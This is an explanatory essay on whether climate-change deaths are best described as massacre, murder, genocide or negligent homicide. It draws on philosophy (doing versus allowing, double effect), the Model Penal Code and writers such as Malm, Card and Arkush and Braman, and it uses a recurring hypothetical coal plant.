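# Climate Deaths as Massacre or Negligence: What the Moral Label Changes

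## Climate deaths and the moral terms applied to them

Climate deaths are deaths that would have happened later, or not at all, without the warming that people cause, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas. Scientists foresaw such deaths well before they became common, and the burning continued. Some people call the result mass murder, some call it negligence, some call it a failure to help people in danger, and others think none of these terms fits. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many people die and whose emissions contributed. Much of the rest concerns terms that moral philosophers and criminal lawyers developed for far smaller cases, with one killer, one victim and a few minutes between the act and the death.

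Warming kills in several ways. Heat causes heat stroke, worsens heart disease and injures the kidneys. Storms and floods kill directly. In *Climate change*, the philosopher John Broome adds that a warmer climate also kills more slowly, by increasing people's exposure to malaria and diarrhoea and by disrupting farming, which leads to poverty, chronic hunger and sometimes famine. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization, named much the same causes in the Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report*, an annual review by a large research collaboration on climate and health.

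Killick (2026), in *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality*, a data page of the same collaboration, estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people worldwide in 2023 and attributes 71.5% of those deaths, or roughly 508,000, to climate change. The researchers behind the figure, among them Joan Ballester and Jorge Ruiz-Cabrejos, used mortality records from 129 countries to model how death rates vary with temperature. They ran the model on the temperatures of 2023 and on the temperatures the world would have had without human-caused warming, and attributed the difference in deaths to climate change. They assumed that people's sensitivity to heat stays constant over time, so the figure may be too high if people have adapted, and death tolls of this kind remain disputed. Still, the estimate for heat alone is close to the toll that Broome, writing when the world had warmed by less than one degree, expected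 climate change to reach only some decades later, which was about half a million deaths a year from all causes.

The figure excludes deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution, which would occur even if carbon dioxide caused no warming. *Climate Homicide*, a 2024 law review article by Arkush and Braman, cites an estimate of more than 8 million such deaths a year and treats them separately from climate deaths.

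### Massacre, murder, genocide, homicide

In ordinary English, a massacre is the deliberate killing of many defenseless people by identifiable killers at a particular place and time. Each part of this definition is hard to apply to climate deaths.

Deliberateness is the hardest condition to apply when calling climate deaths a massacre. Power companies burn coal on purpose, but hardly anyone burns it in order to kill people. The deaths count as deliberate only if the word covers deaths that someone foresees and accepts.

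Climate deaths also have no single killer. The emissions behind a heat death in 2023 came from companies, governments and a great many ordinary customers over generations. Arkush and Braman quote the legal scholar Douglas Kysar, who wrote that greenhouse gases make "both all of us and none of us responsible". Nor do the deaths form a single event with clear limits. A heat wave has dates, but the emissions that made it worse do not, and Broome sees no clear end to the killing.

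Of the features of a massacre, defenceless victims are the easiest to find in climate deaths. Older people, women and people who are already ill are the most vulnerable to heat, and many of them cannot escape it. The fit is still imperfect, because some of the dead will have contributed to the warming by burning plenty of fuel themselves, whereas villagers shot by soldiers have done nothing to contribute to their own deaths.

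Perhaps for these reasons, most writers who want a strong word choose mass killing, murder or genocide over massacre. Arkush and Braman cite activists and journalists who call oil executives "mass murderers". Their own phrase is "mass homicide", which is broader because homicide includes careless killings as well as murders. Genocide is narrower because the 1948 UN convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Mass killing is a convenient term that covers massacre, mass murder and genocide, all of which imply many victims and someone who kills them.

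### The coal plant

An invented example makes the terms easier to compare. A company is about to open a coal plant. Climate scientists tell its owners that the plant's emissions will contribute, through warming alone, to about 100 deaths over the next century. The owners believe them but open the plant anyway because they want to sell electricity. They don't want anyone to die, and they would be delighted if the forecast turned out wrong.

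"About 100" is an expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities. Broome uses a fire extinguisher to explain why that number matters. An extinguisher is worth buying even though your house will probably never burn down, because the small chance of a very bad fire outweighs the price. An expected toll of 100 may mean that close to 100 people will almost surely die, or it may mean a one-in-five chance that 500 die and a four-in-five chance that nobody does. Expected value theory ranks the two plants as equally bad in terms of deaths, but criminal law treats their owners differently.

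### Killing and letting die

Doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means not preventing it when one could. When the harm is death, the distinction is between killing and letting die. Many people hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The classic illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* is James Rachels's pair of bathtub cases from 1975. Smith kills his young cousin by drowning him in the bath. Jones means to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

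An agent can do harm, rather than merely allow it, even if the harm would have happened without them. Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if Franz stays at home. The prisoner would have died either way, but Franz plainly killed him. Similarly, the coal plant's owners may say that a rival would have built one if they had not. That may be true, and it may affect how much good a refusal would have done, but it does not mean that the owners merely allowed the harm.

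Philippa Foot looked instead at the agent's relation to the chain of events that ends in the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the chain or by keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped it or by failing to put one up. The owners of the plant seem to do harm, since they feed a chain that runs from their chimney through the atmosphere to the people who die. A minister who repeals a rule that would have blocked the plant allows the harm, because the repeal removes a barrier. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett disagree and count removing a barrier as doing harm.

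A poisoner puts a lethal dose in a teapot in the morning and could still warn the drinker at noon. Staying silent would fall somewhere between a second killing and ignoring a stranger's accident. She would be letting herself do harm, which means failing to stop her own earlier act from harming someone. The plant's owners will be in that position ten years on, when the carbon dioxide they have already released is in the air and they could pay to remove it or to protect the people it endangers.

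### Intention, foresight and double effect

Whether someone does or allows a harm is separate from whether they intend it. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has killed without intending to, while a man who lets a child drown to inherit the child's money has intended a death without killing anyone. People intend a death when they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and foresee a death when they expect it as a side effect.

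The standard example comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, so he needs them to die. A tactical bomber aims at a factory and expects the same number of civilians to die nearby, but if they all somehow survived, his plan would have worked just as well. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which sets four conditions:

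1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a reason for permitting the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* gives a similar list and adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, went further, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

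The plant's owners easily meet the first three conditions of the doctrine of double effect, because generating electricity is a decent thing to do, they do not want the deaths, and the deaths are not how they produce the power. But the doctrine does not clear them unless they can show that the electricity is worth about 100 lives and, if Walzer is right, that they could not have supplied it with wind, gas or fewer hours of coal at a cost they ought to bear. Foreseeing deaths without intending them is not a sufficient defence, though the doctrine is often misread that way. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones may foresee the death without intending it, but that does not excuse the death.

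### Four mental states in criminal law

Criminal law makes finer distinctions. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states, distinguishes four states of mind. For a result such as a death, a person acts purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. In these last two cases, the lapse must be gross by the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

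A few changes to what the plant's owners know and want move them through all four.

| What the owners know and want | Mental state |
|---|---|
| The company pays pensions to old people in a hot region, and the owners open the plant so that more of them will die early | Purpose |
| They believe the forecast of about 100 deaths and want none of them (the original case) | Knowledge |
| Scientists give one chance in five of 500 deaths and otherwise none; the owners understand this and go ahead regardless | Recklessness, if the risk is unjustifiable |
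| Nobody at the company asks about deaths, though any careful operator would have | Negligence |
| The year is 1880 and no reasonable person could have seen the risk | None of the four |

The law thus divides what philosophers call foresight into two mental states, knowledge and recklessness, according to how sure the person is. The owners act knowingly in the original case and at most recklessly in the gamble, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Purpose doesn't require any particular level of certainty, so the owners with the pension scheme act purposely even if their hopes are unlikely to come true.

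The original case does not fit its row in the table exactly. The owners are practically certain that someone will die, but they could not name any victim, and the scientists told them that the plant would "contribute to" deaths, which may or may not be the same as causing them. The Code also treats "intentionally" as a synonym of "purposely", so under its definitions the owners do not kill intentionally, even if they kill knowingly.

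"Reckless" includes a judgment that the risk was unjustifiable, whereas "knowing" leaves open whether the act was justified. Owners who opened the plant to keep hospitals running through a blackout would know just as much, and any justification would have to be considered separately. Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state also counts as proof of the less culpable ones. A prosecutor can therefore charge the owners with negligence and prove it by showing that they knew, even though calling them negligent in everyday speech suggests that they did not. This matters for Arkush and Braman's argument that prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with homicide.

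### What a label may change

Suppose that everyone agrees on the facts about the plant and still argues over the word. Four things could hang on the answer.

The moral label may change who counts as a cause. "The owners killed 100 people" presents the owners as the cause, while "The owners failed to prevent 100 deaths" suggests that the weather or everyone's combined emissions caused them. A failure to act can also be a cause in a loose sense, as when a plant dies because someone never watered it. But under the *Model Penal Code*, an omission alone is a crime only if the relevant statute makes it one or the person had a legal duty to act.

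The label may change how grave the wrong is, but not in a simple way. Quinn argued that the distinction between doing and allowing concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Killing someone takes far more to justify than not saving them, but when neither is justified, the two may be equally bad. Blame then depends largely on motive and expected harm. If Quinn is right, a critic who has shown that the plant had no adequate justification gains less from the word "killed" than one who is still arguing the point.

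The owners' obligations to the victims may also change. Foot linked doing harm to negative rights (rights against interference) and allowing harm to positive rights (rights to aid). Negative rights are generally stronger. If running the plant violates a right against interference, the victims and their families have a claim on the owners in particular to stop and to compensate for the damage. If the owners merely withhold aid, the claim is weaker, and it is hard to see why it should fall on them more than on anyone else with money to spare.

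Last, the word may change what others are permitted to do to stop the deaths. Frances Kamm adapts Rachels's case of the two cousins by supposing that a death could bring the drowned boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, who drowned the boy, for this purpose, but impermissible to kill Jones, who let him drown. People who share that intuition will think that outsiders may impose heavier losses on a killer than on a bystander. Lesser measures might follow the same pattern, such as closing the plant by law, seizing its profits, or blocking its gates. But Smith held one boy under the water with his own hands, and people who call climate deaths mass killing have to show that the plant's owners are similar enough to him for the comparison to apply.

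## The case for calling climate deaths mass killing

People who call climate deaths mass killing argue that someone who knows a profitable business will kill a great many people, and carries on with it, is not far from a mass murderer. The stronger the evidence, the closer they think the two become. They rarely claim that anyone wants the victims dead, but they think the lack of such a wish matters less than we tend to assume.

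In *Call climate change what it is*, the American essayist Rebecca Solnit (2014) responded to a climate group's press release, which said that scientists linked a changing climate to a rise in violence. She took this to mean that ordinary people would behave badly as the world warmed, and thought it put the blame in the wrong place. Warming is itself violence, she wrote, and the people most responsible for it are rich. She argued that the poor have to hurt each other by hand, with a knife, a gun or a car, while the very wealthy can do harm on an industrial scale without acting in person, by building a factory that collapses on its workers or taking a country to war. Her main example was Exxon Mobil, which had just told investors that none of its oil and gas reserves would become worthless in the ground. Solnit took this as a promise to keep profiting from the "intentional destruction of the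 Earth".

Solnit is right that distance and machinery don't make a death any gentler. But "violence" is too broad a word to settle whether climate deaths are killings. A president who starts a war sends soldiers to kill people, while the owner of a badly built factory hopes it will stay up, if only to protect his property. Solnit calls both violence. And when she uses "intentional" about Exxon, she is referring to the destruction of the planet, which leaves open what Exxon intends for the people on it.

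Seven years later, on 8 April 2021, Holocaust Remembrance Day, 24 genocide scholars and human rights practitioners made the comparison with murderers explicit in a statement on the climate. It appears in full in The Mirror-Spectator's *Genocide Scholars Warn that Billions Could Die through Climate Breakdown*. Taner Akçam, a historian of the Armenian genocide, had spent about a year pressing his colleagues to take up the subject, and Mark Levene led the drafting. The signatories expect heat, failed harvests and flooded land to displace and kill hundreds of millions of people, if not billions, and some estimates of the total toll reach a billion. They criticise their own field for studying fascist and totalitarian states while leaving companies off the list of perpetrators, and they suspect that scholars in wealthy countries criticise the companies less partly because they enjoy the products.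 They call the process "omnicide", the killing of everyone, and write that the big national and corporate polluters should answer for the deaths "in precisely the same way as other more recognised génocidaires".

The signatories discuss who suffers and who profits, but not whether the polluters meant to destroy anyone, which is the main question a court would have to decide in a genocide case. They also expect rich states to use lethal force at their borders against people fleeing ruined land. Calling those deaths killings requires no new theory, since a guard who shoots a refugee is a killer in the ordinary sense.

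### Malm's argument

Andreas Malm, who teaches human ecology at Lund University in Sweden and defends sabotage against fossil fuel infrastructure, has addressed the problem of intention. In *When Does the Fightback Begin?* (2021), he compared an oil executive with Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who murdered George Floyd. Malm wrote that Chauvin obviously intended to kill, while the executive only wants to make money. But once it's clear that making the money kills multitudes, he argued, "this absence of intention begins to fill up".

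Malm (2024) developed the idea three years later in a Beirut lecture, *The Destruction of Palestine Is the Destruction of the Earth*. The lecture was mainly about the war in Gaza, which he calls a genocide, and it used climate deaths as a comparison. His example was the Libyan city of Derna, where in September 2023 Storm Daniel dropped about 70 times the month's usual rainfall. The water burst two dams and flooded the city at night, killing about 11,300 people. Researchers estimated that warming had made the flood fifty times more likely, and Malm calls that night the decade's most intense case so far of "mass killing by climate change". The estimate doesn't support his further claim that only warming could have caused the flood, because an event that became fifty times likelier may still have been possible before. Sounder dams might also have saved many of the dead, whatever caused the rain.

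His argument about intention does not depend on Derna, though. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who built the coal economy did not know that its carbon dioxide would kill anyone.
2. Fossil fuel companies have always wanted money, and they do not choose victims.
3. Climate science has since shown that their products will certainly kill people, even though nobody can say in advance whether the dead will be in Libya, Congo, Bangladesh or Peru.
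4. The companies know this and keep expanding.
5. People who knowingly hurt others do so on purpose.
6. The killing has therefore become more purposeful, and it becomes more so every year that business continues as usual.

The history in this argument holds up fairly well. In *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, the philosopher Christopher Preston (2017) distinguishes a long period when people changed the climate without knowing it from a later one, starting in earnest towards the end of the twentieth century, when they increasingly knew. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had raised the possibility in 1896, but it took about another hundred years to be widely recognised. In nineteenth-century Manchester, the extra carbon dioxide went "hidden and unnoticed" in the factory smoke, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Overshoot* (2025), a review of a book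 by Malm and Wim Carton.

Establishing when a particular company knew is harder. The New Republic's *The Case for Calling Climate Change “Genocide”* lists several possible dates. A senior Exxon scientist warned the firm's managers in 1977. In June 1988 James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure emissions were warming the planet. But these dates concern knowledge that the planet would warm, and Malm's argument requires that the companies knew people would die. That knowledge presumably came later and in stages.

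In the preface to their book, published in edited form by openDemocracy as *Our leaders surrendered to climate breakdown. We don’t have to follow them*, Malm and Carton write that in 2018 the UN's climate panel set out the dangers of warming beyond 1.5°C, and governments confirmed their commitment to that limit. Within a few years, warming was approaching the limit and companies were still expanding their fossil fuel infrastructure. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer adds that the five largest oil companies put much of their record 2022 profits into more production. So the firms Malm accuses are expanding production, not just running down old wells while they look for something else to sell.

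In the Beirut lecture, Malm says of the climate deaths, "This is not genocide", and reports that he and Carton "toy with the term paupericide", the killing of the poor, in their book. He applies the term to the relentless expansion of fossil fuel infrastructure past the limits of a liveable planet. The edited preface omits the word and refers to surrender instead. Paupericide seems to be a label that Malm is trying out, one that describes who mostly dies rather than whom anybody is trying to kill.

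### Does certain knowledge amount to intention?

The whole case depends on the claim that people who knowingly hurt others do so on purpose. Malm takes this claim from Steve Schleicher, a prosecutor in Derek Chauvin's trial for the murder of George Floyd, who told the jury that when an action hurts a person "and you know it, you're doing it on purpose". The line made sense in that trial, but the most serious count on which the jury convicted Chauvin was *unintentional* second-degree murder, which required proof that he assaulted Floyd on purpose, not that he meant Floyd to die. A man who keeps his knee on someone's neck and knows that it hurts is plainly assaulting him deliberately, but it doesn't follow that someone who sells oil, knowing that somebody somewhere will drown as a result, is drowning people deliberately.

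The doctrine of double effect counts against Malm's argument, because an oil company resembles the tactical bomber, whose plan does not need anyone to die. If everyone downstream of the company's emissions survived, it would sell the same oil at the same price. Even if the company were certain that people would die, it would be foreseeing their deaths, not intending them.

Malm recognizes the problem and answers that there is no sharp line between intention and indifference. He cites an Israeli strike on the Jabaliya refugee camp in October 2023 that killed at least 126 civilians, by his count, when the stated aim was to kill one Hamas commander. He asks whether the attackers intended those deaths or just didn't care. But this is a tactical bomber's case with a very bad ratio of deaths to military gain. Many people would condemn the strike because killing 126 civilians to kill one commander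 is outrageously disproportionate, and they can say that without deciding what the pilots intended.

Criminal law gives Malm some support. Since the House of Lords decided *Woollin* in 1998, a jury in England may find that a defendant intended a death if the death was virtually certain and the defendant realised it, which is close to Malm's principle. The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes purpose from knowledge but treats either as enough for murder. Under both approaches, defendants who were certain they would kill cannot defend themselves by saying they did not want to.

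Philosophers have also stretched intention by appealing to closeness. Philippa Foot discussed cave explorers who are trapped by rising water behind a companion stuck in the only exit. They blow him up and say that they only meant to clear the way out. Foot found this absurd, and held that anything very close to what we are aiming at counts as part of the aim. Preston decides that this doesn't apply to fossil fuels, because higher living standards and a warmer planet are such different things. He may be a little generous, since burning coal and making carbon dioxide are a single chemical process, and people who intend the first can hardly say they don't intend the second. But an ocean, a storm and two failed dams come between the gas and a death in Derna. Closeness could at most make the emission intentional, which nobody disputes.

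Preston does offer a way to reach a severe verdict without intention. He uses a relative form of the doctrine, which reduces blame for a side effect without removing it. Well-meaning emitters, like the coal plant's owners, struggle to meet only the requirement that the good be important enough to justify the harm. This has become harder as people have learned more about the harm. Preston thinks emissions that lift people out of extreme poverty can still meet the requirement. He doubts that what the philosopher Henry Shue calls "luxury" emissions can, and he notes that in many countries only a limited share of emissions helps the poor.

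He then compares emitting carbon with stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might shift rainfall and leave some populations worse off. Preston argues that someone who deliberately altered the climate may be no more to blame for such harms than someone who altered it as a by-product of making electricity, and could well be less to blame, though most people would expect the reverse. He assumes a benevolent engineer with strong evidence that the scheme will help far more people than it hurts. This engineer doesn't know who will suffer, or how much, whereas the harms of carbon are relatively certain. The engineer may also be acting under something like duress, with only bad options left, and for a goal more urgent than most uses of fossil fuels.

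Preston himself raises several objections. Engineering the climate may be wrong in principle, and cutting emissions may achieve the same result with less harm. Foot's point about closeness also counts against the engineer more than the emitter, since a helpful change in the climate is hard to separate from a harmful one. Still, the comparison shows that certainty and weak reasons can make a side effect very blameworthy without turning it into an aim. Malm's phrase works better as a description of blame, which builds up over the years as knowledge improves and excuses weaken.

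### Genocide in law

Calling climate deaths genocide, the strongest of these labels, requires meeting the definition in the 1948 Genocide Convention. The Convention lists five kinds of act: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction in whole or in part", preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. These acts count as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", meaning that they target the victims because they belong to it.

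Climate deaths do not meet the Genocide Convention's requirements on intent or on the group targeted. Malm himself says that fossil fuels kill "randomly, blindly, indiscriminately". The dead are disproportionately poor, but the Convention does not protect the poor as a group, and nobody burns coal in order to kill them.

People who defend the charge of genocide often go back to Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word. Galligan (2022), in *Re-theorising the genocide-ecocide nexus*, is among the researchers who prefer Lemkin's broader idea of genocide to the Convention's. Lemkin saw genocide as a gradual process that could destroy a people's culture as well as their bodies, and he thought it was closely bound up with colonialism. Some climate harms come much closer to genocide under that definition. Tony de Brum, a leader of the Marshall Islands, whose low-lying land the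 sea is already flooding, said in 2015 that displacing a population and destroying its language and traditions was "equivalent in our minds to genocide". George Poitras of the Mikisew Cree First Nation had said much the same about the Alberta tar sands in 2007, arguing that a people who lose their land stop being that people.

These are serious claims, but they concern particular peoples and the loss of a way of life. They do not show that a heat death in a European flat is part of a genocide. The question of intent also remains. Galligan says the Convention's intent requirement rules out most cases of ecocide, the large-scale destruction of ecosystems, because the usual goal is profit and the destruction of a people is a consequence that somebody finds acceptable.

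The reply closest to the law is that courts can infer intent from conduct. The New Republic essay cites Jean-Paul Akayesu's conviction for genocide in Rwanda, and an interpretation of English common law under which people can be held responsible for a crime if they knew what their conduct would cause. But judges infer genocidal intent from conduct that is hard to explain without it, such as hunting down one ethnic group and sparing its neighbours. Selling oil to everybody is easily explained without any wish to destroy anyone. The same essay concedes that the penalties for genocide most likely could not be applied to climate change, and that "genocide" would serve as a scholarly definition or a polemical accusation.

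This is why writers keep coining words such as omnicide, paupericide and humanicide, which are meant to keep the gravity of genocide but drop the requirement of intent, which climate change can't meet. The Marxist sociologist Michael Löwy proposes "humanicide", the partial or total extermination of humanity, in a Portuguese-language article on the site of IHU (2025), a Brazilian research institute. He accepts that it is unintentional, and says that the culprits are indifferent to what their actions do to people.

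### Evil without intent

The American philosopher Claudia Card offered a grave label, "evil", that doesn't require the wrongdoer to want the harm. In her book *Confronting Evils* she defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harm, produced by inexcusable wrongdoing". The wrongdoer needn't even foresee the harm, as long as a reasonable person would have. In *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, Beit-Arie (2024) argues that climate change meets this definition, using rising seas and worsening storms on coasts and islands as the test case.

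The harm is foreseeable, since the effects of greenhouse gases are common knowledge. Card calls a harm intolerable when it makes a life not worth living from the point of view of the person living it, by taking away basic necessities or causing severe suffering. Death clearly qualifies. Beit-Arie argues that forced displacement does too, because people who lose their homeland also lose part of their identity and their community, and that living under the threat causes a fear severe enough to count. The argument about fear is the least convincing of these, but this debate is about deaths, so the case doesn't depend on fear or displacement.

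The remaining condition is inexcusable wrongdoing. For Card, a harm is inexcusable when there is no morally defensible reason for the practice that causes it. An opponent will point out that emissions, unlike most mass killings, bring heat, light and cheap food to billions of people, including many of those at risk. Beit-Arie replies that convenience has no moral weight against intolerable harm, and adopts the philosopher Derek Bell's principle that we have a duty not to accept benefits that come from violating human rights.

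Beit-Arie's examples, same-day delivery and a wider choice of flights, make this judgment look easier than it is, because few people would let a stranger drown for either. A refrigerator in a village clinic is much harder to condemn. Beit-Arie partly concedes this, saying that not every good or service that releases greenhouse gases is inexcusable and that the word applies to continued reliance on ones we could easily avoid. This position is sensible but narrower than the claim that climate change is evil. It also returns to Preston's question about whether the good is important enough to justify the harm. People who disagree about which emissions are justified will disagree about which ones are evil, for the same reasons.

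Card's label "evil" has another limitation for anyone who wants to accuse somebody. She allowed that people can suffer intolerable harm from an indefensible practice "even though no one is culpable". Beit-Arie relies on this to answer the objection that too many people emit for anyone to pick out the guilty. That is a fair answer, but mass killing implies a killer. Since a harm need only be reasonably foreseeable, a company that carelessly never asked about deaths could also be doing evil. Calling something evil expresses how bad it is and how urgently people should stop it, which is what Card wanted the word for, but leaves open whether the people responsible are murderers or merely careless.

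### The Holocaust comparison

At the 2021 UN climate summit in Glasgow, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, told the BBC that history would judge the leaders there more harshly than the politicians of the 1930s who had seen what was happening in Nazi Germany. He said failure would allow "a genocide on an infinitely greater scale", brought about "indirectly, by negligence, recklessness". He soon apologised, saying it was never right to make comparisons with Nazi atrocities.

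Campaigners for Holocaust remembrance had been objecting to such comparisons for years. In 2021 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, complained about activists who warn of a "Climate Holocaust". It argued that these comparisons blur what was specific about the Holocaust, the genocide of the Jews, and also blur whatever people are comparing it to. The Nazis set out to kill every Jew they could reach, so a reader who is told that burning coal is the same sort of thing will misunderstand the Holocaust. The reader will also misunderstand climate change, where there is no group of planners to arrest, the people at fault include many of the victims' own neighbours, and cheaper clean energy can prevent killing that no one intended.

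Welby's remark survives this better than his apology suggests. He was comparing two groups of onlookers, politicians who saw a catastrophe coming and did too little. Al Gore, then a US senator, made the same kind of comparison in a 1989 newspaper article called "An Ecological Kristallnacht". Such a comparison doesn't imply that emitters resemble Nazis. The Holocaust historian Omer Bartov, who dislikes environmental histories of the Holocaust, instead predicts that floods, crop failures and scarcity will set people against each other, and that some of those conflicts may turn genocidal. The future killers in his forecast would have ordinary murderous intentions.

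The objection does apply to the genocide scholars' demand that polluters answer "in precisely the same way" as génocidaires. It also shows that Welby's wording was odd, because genocide by negligence is a contradiction in law. He used the gravest word available for a much lesser kind of fault.

### The coal plant

The owners of the coal plant believe that its emissions will contribute to about 100 deaths, though they don't want anyone to die. Solnit would call their conduct violence. Malm would say that they kill, and their hope that the forecast is wrong would probably not sway him, since they could avoid contributing to the deaths by not opening the plant. He would judge a company that opened the same plant in 1880 differently, and he would judge these owners more harshly if they added a second boiler after ten years of worsening heat waves. If they also paid for advertisements casting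 doubt on scientists whom they privately believed, the deaths would still be a side effect, but the owners would now be working to stop other people from preventing them.

None of this is genocide, even if nearly all the dead are poor farmers in one region. It would be genocide if the owners had built the plant to destroy all or part of an ethnic group.

Under Card's definition, the verdict depends on who needs the electricity and whether they could get it another way. If the plant supplies homes and clinics in a poor district that has no other affordable source, the owners have a real moral reason for opening it, though perhaps not a sufficient one. If a wind farm could have supplied the same customers at a similar price, the owners have hardly any reason beyond their own profit, and "mass killing" starts to look like a reasonable description. Most of us would call a factory's owners killers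 if they let poison run into a reservoir to save the cost of treating it, knowing that about 100 people would die, and we wouldn't ask whether they wanted anyone dead. The plant's owners differ mainly in that their emissions mix with everyone else's.

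## The case for calling them negligent or reckless homicide

Someone can be guilty of homicide without wanting anybody to die. US courts regularly convict drivers, nurses and parents whose carelessness killed a person, and prosecutors in those cases don't have to prove intent to kill. This makes negligent or reckless homicide an obvious charge for people who hold oil companies responsible for climate deaths but doubt that "mass murder" fits.

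David Arkush and Donald Braman argue that state prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every grade of criminal homicide short of first-degree murder. Arkush runs the climate programme at Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, and Braman teaches law at George Washington University. They define criminal homicide as causing a death, by an act or an omission, with a culpable state of mind. No prosecutor had brought such a case when they published in 2024.

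They leave first-degree murder aside because they consider only unintentional killing. They don't claim that the companies meant to kill anyone, or even that the companies meant any harm by misleading the public. In their view, the deaths are a side effect of the pursuit of profit, so they concede the point about intent, which gives Malm the most trouble.

They also point out how little it takes to convict an ordinary person of homicide. A father crossed the road from a park to talk to a friend, and a car killed his five-year-old son, who had followed him. A court convicted the father of involuntary homicide. A man who tried to shoplift razor blades was guilty of felony murder because one of the guards who handcuffed him died of a heart attack. Neither man had decades of warnings from scientists. One could respond to this contrast by sparing the father, and many people would. But the cases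 do show that US courts don't reserve homicide for villains.

### Act and cause

Homicide is a result offence, so almost any conduct can qualify if it causes a death and the person had a culpable state of mind. Extracting, advertising and selling oil therefore satisfies the conduct requirement. Arkush and Braman also cite the oil companies' campaigns to mislead the public, which they think kept customers and legislators from acting sooner.

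Causation is harder to prove. In states that follow the older common law rules, a prosecutor must prove that the death would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence. The prosecution seems likely to fail the but-for test, because if Chevron had never existed, its rivals would presumably have sold much of the same oil and the heat wave would have come anyway.

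Arkush and Braman reply that most courts accept conduct that contributed to a death or hastened it as a cause. In 1977 Georgia's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had thrown a drunk victim off a bridge into a river. The court held that the jury could find he had materially contributed to the death even if he had not directly caused it. In a 2001 California case, a bystander died in a gunfight and nobody could establish who had fired the fatal shot, but the court saw no bar to holding a participant responsible.

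But a gunfight has a handful of participants, and nobody doubts that one of them killed the bystander. Warming has millions of contributors, and for most people who die in a heat wave, nobody can say whether they would have survived a cooler one. Not all courts accept contribution as enough, either. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking several drugs, and experts could say only that the dealer's heroin had contributed. The US Supreme Court refused to apply a federal penalty for cases where death "results" from the drug. The decision interpreted a federal statute and doesn't bind state courts on their own homicide laws, but an oil company's lawyers would surely cite it. How far scientists can trace a death to one company's emissions is a separate, statistical question.

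States whose codes follow the *Model Penal Code* keep the but-for test and loosen the foreseeability test. Jurors decide whether the death was "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on the defendant's guilt. Arkush and Braman welcome this because they expect jurors to grow less forgiving as deaths mount and more documents come out. I expect the same flexibility to help the companies in a town that depends on a refinery.

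Foreseeability is the easier part for prosecutors to prove, because the companies' own researchers predicted much of the harm. The companies could still argue that the people who burn the fuel in their cars and homes break the chain of causation between the companies and the deaths. But a third party's act breaks that chain only if it was unforeseeable and far enough removed from what the defendant did, and oil companies can foresee that people will burn their fuel. Arkush and Braman add that a person whom the defendant has deceived doesn't break the chain either.

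The reply that customers were deceived is weaker for recent purchases. According to one survey, 2019 was the first year in which more than half of Americans were very or extremely sure that global warming was happening. Someone who buys a large car today mostly knows what it emits. Still, a customer's share of the blame doesn't cancel the seller's, just as a doctor's negligence doesn't necessarily clear the attacker who put the patient in hospital.

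### What the companies knew, and when

In 1954 scientists at the California Institute of Technology told the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, that burning fossil fuels had raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about 5 percent in a century. Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, published its own paper on the subject in 1957. Two years later, at an event for the industry's hundredth anniversary, the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives that burning their product would melt the ice cap and submerge New York, and reminded them that a considerable share of humanity lives near the coast.

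The warnings became more specific in the 1970s. James Black, a scientific adviser at Exxon, told the company's Management Committee that warming could leave the farm output of entire nations "reduced or destroyed". He thought hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. In 1979, at a vice president's request, Exxon researchers wrote that seas would rise by four feet and that all of the tropics would become less habitable. The February 1980 minutes of an American Petroleum Institute task force that included members from Exxon, Texaco and Amoco give a timetable: 1°C of warming by 2005, "barely noticeable"; 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences; and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects".

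Malm's argument lacked evidence that companies foresaw deaths as well as warming, and these papers partly supply it. A warning that whole nations may lose their harvests strongly suggests deaths. But none of the warnings Arkush and Braman quote gives a death toll, and a defence lawyer could cite other documents. Exxon papers from 1980 and 1982 report that participants at a scientific workshop thought the problem "not as significant to mankind as a nuclear holocaust or world famine". A jury could reasonably take that as slight reassurance.

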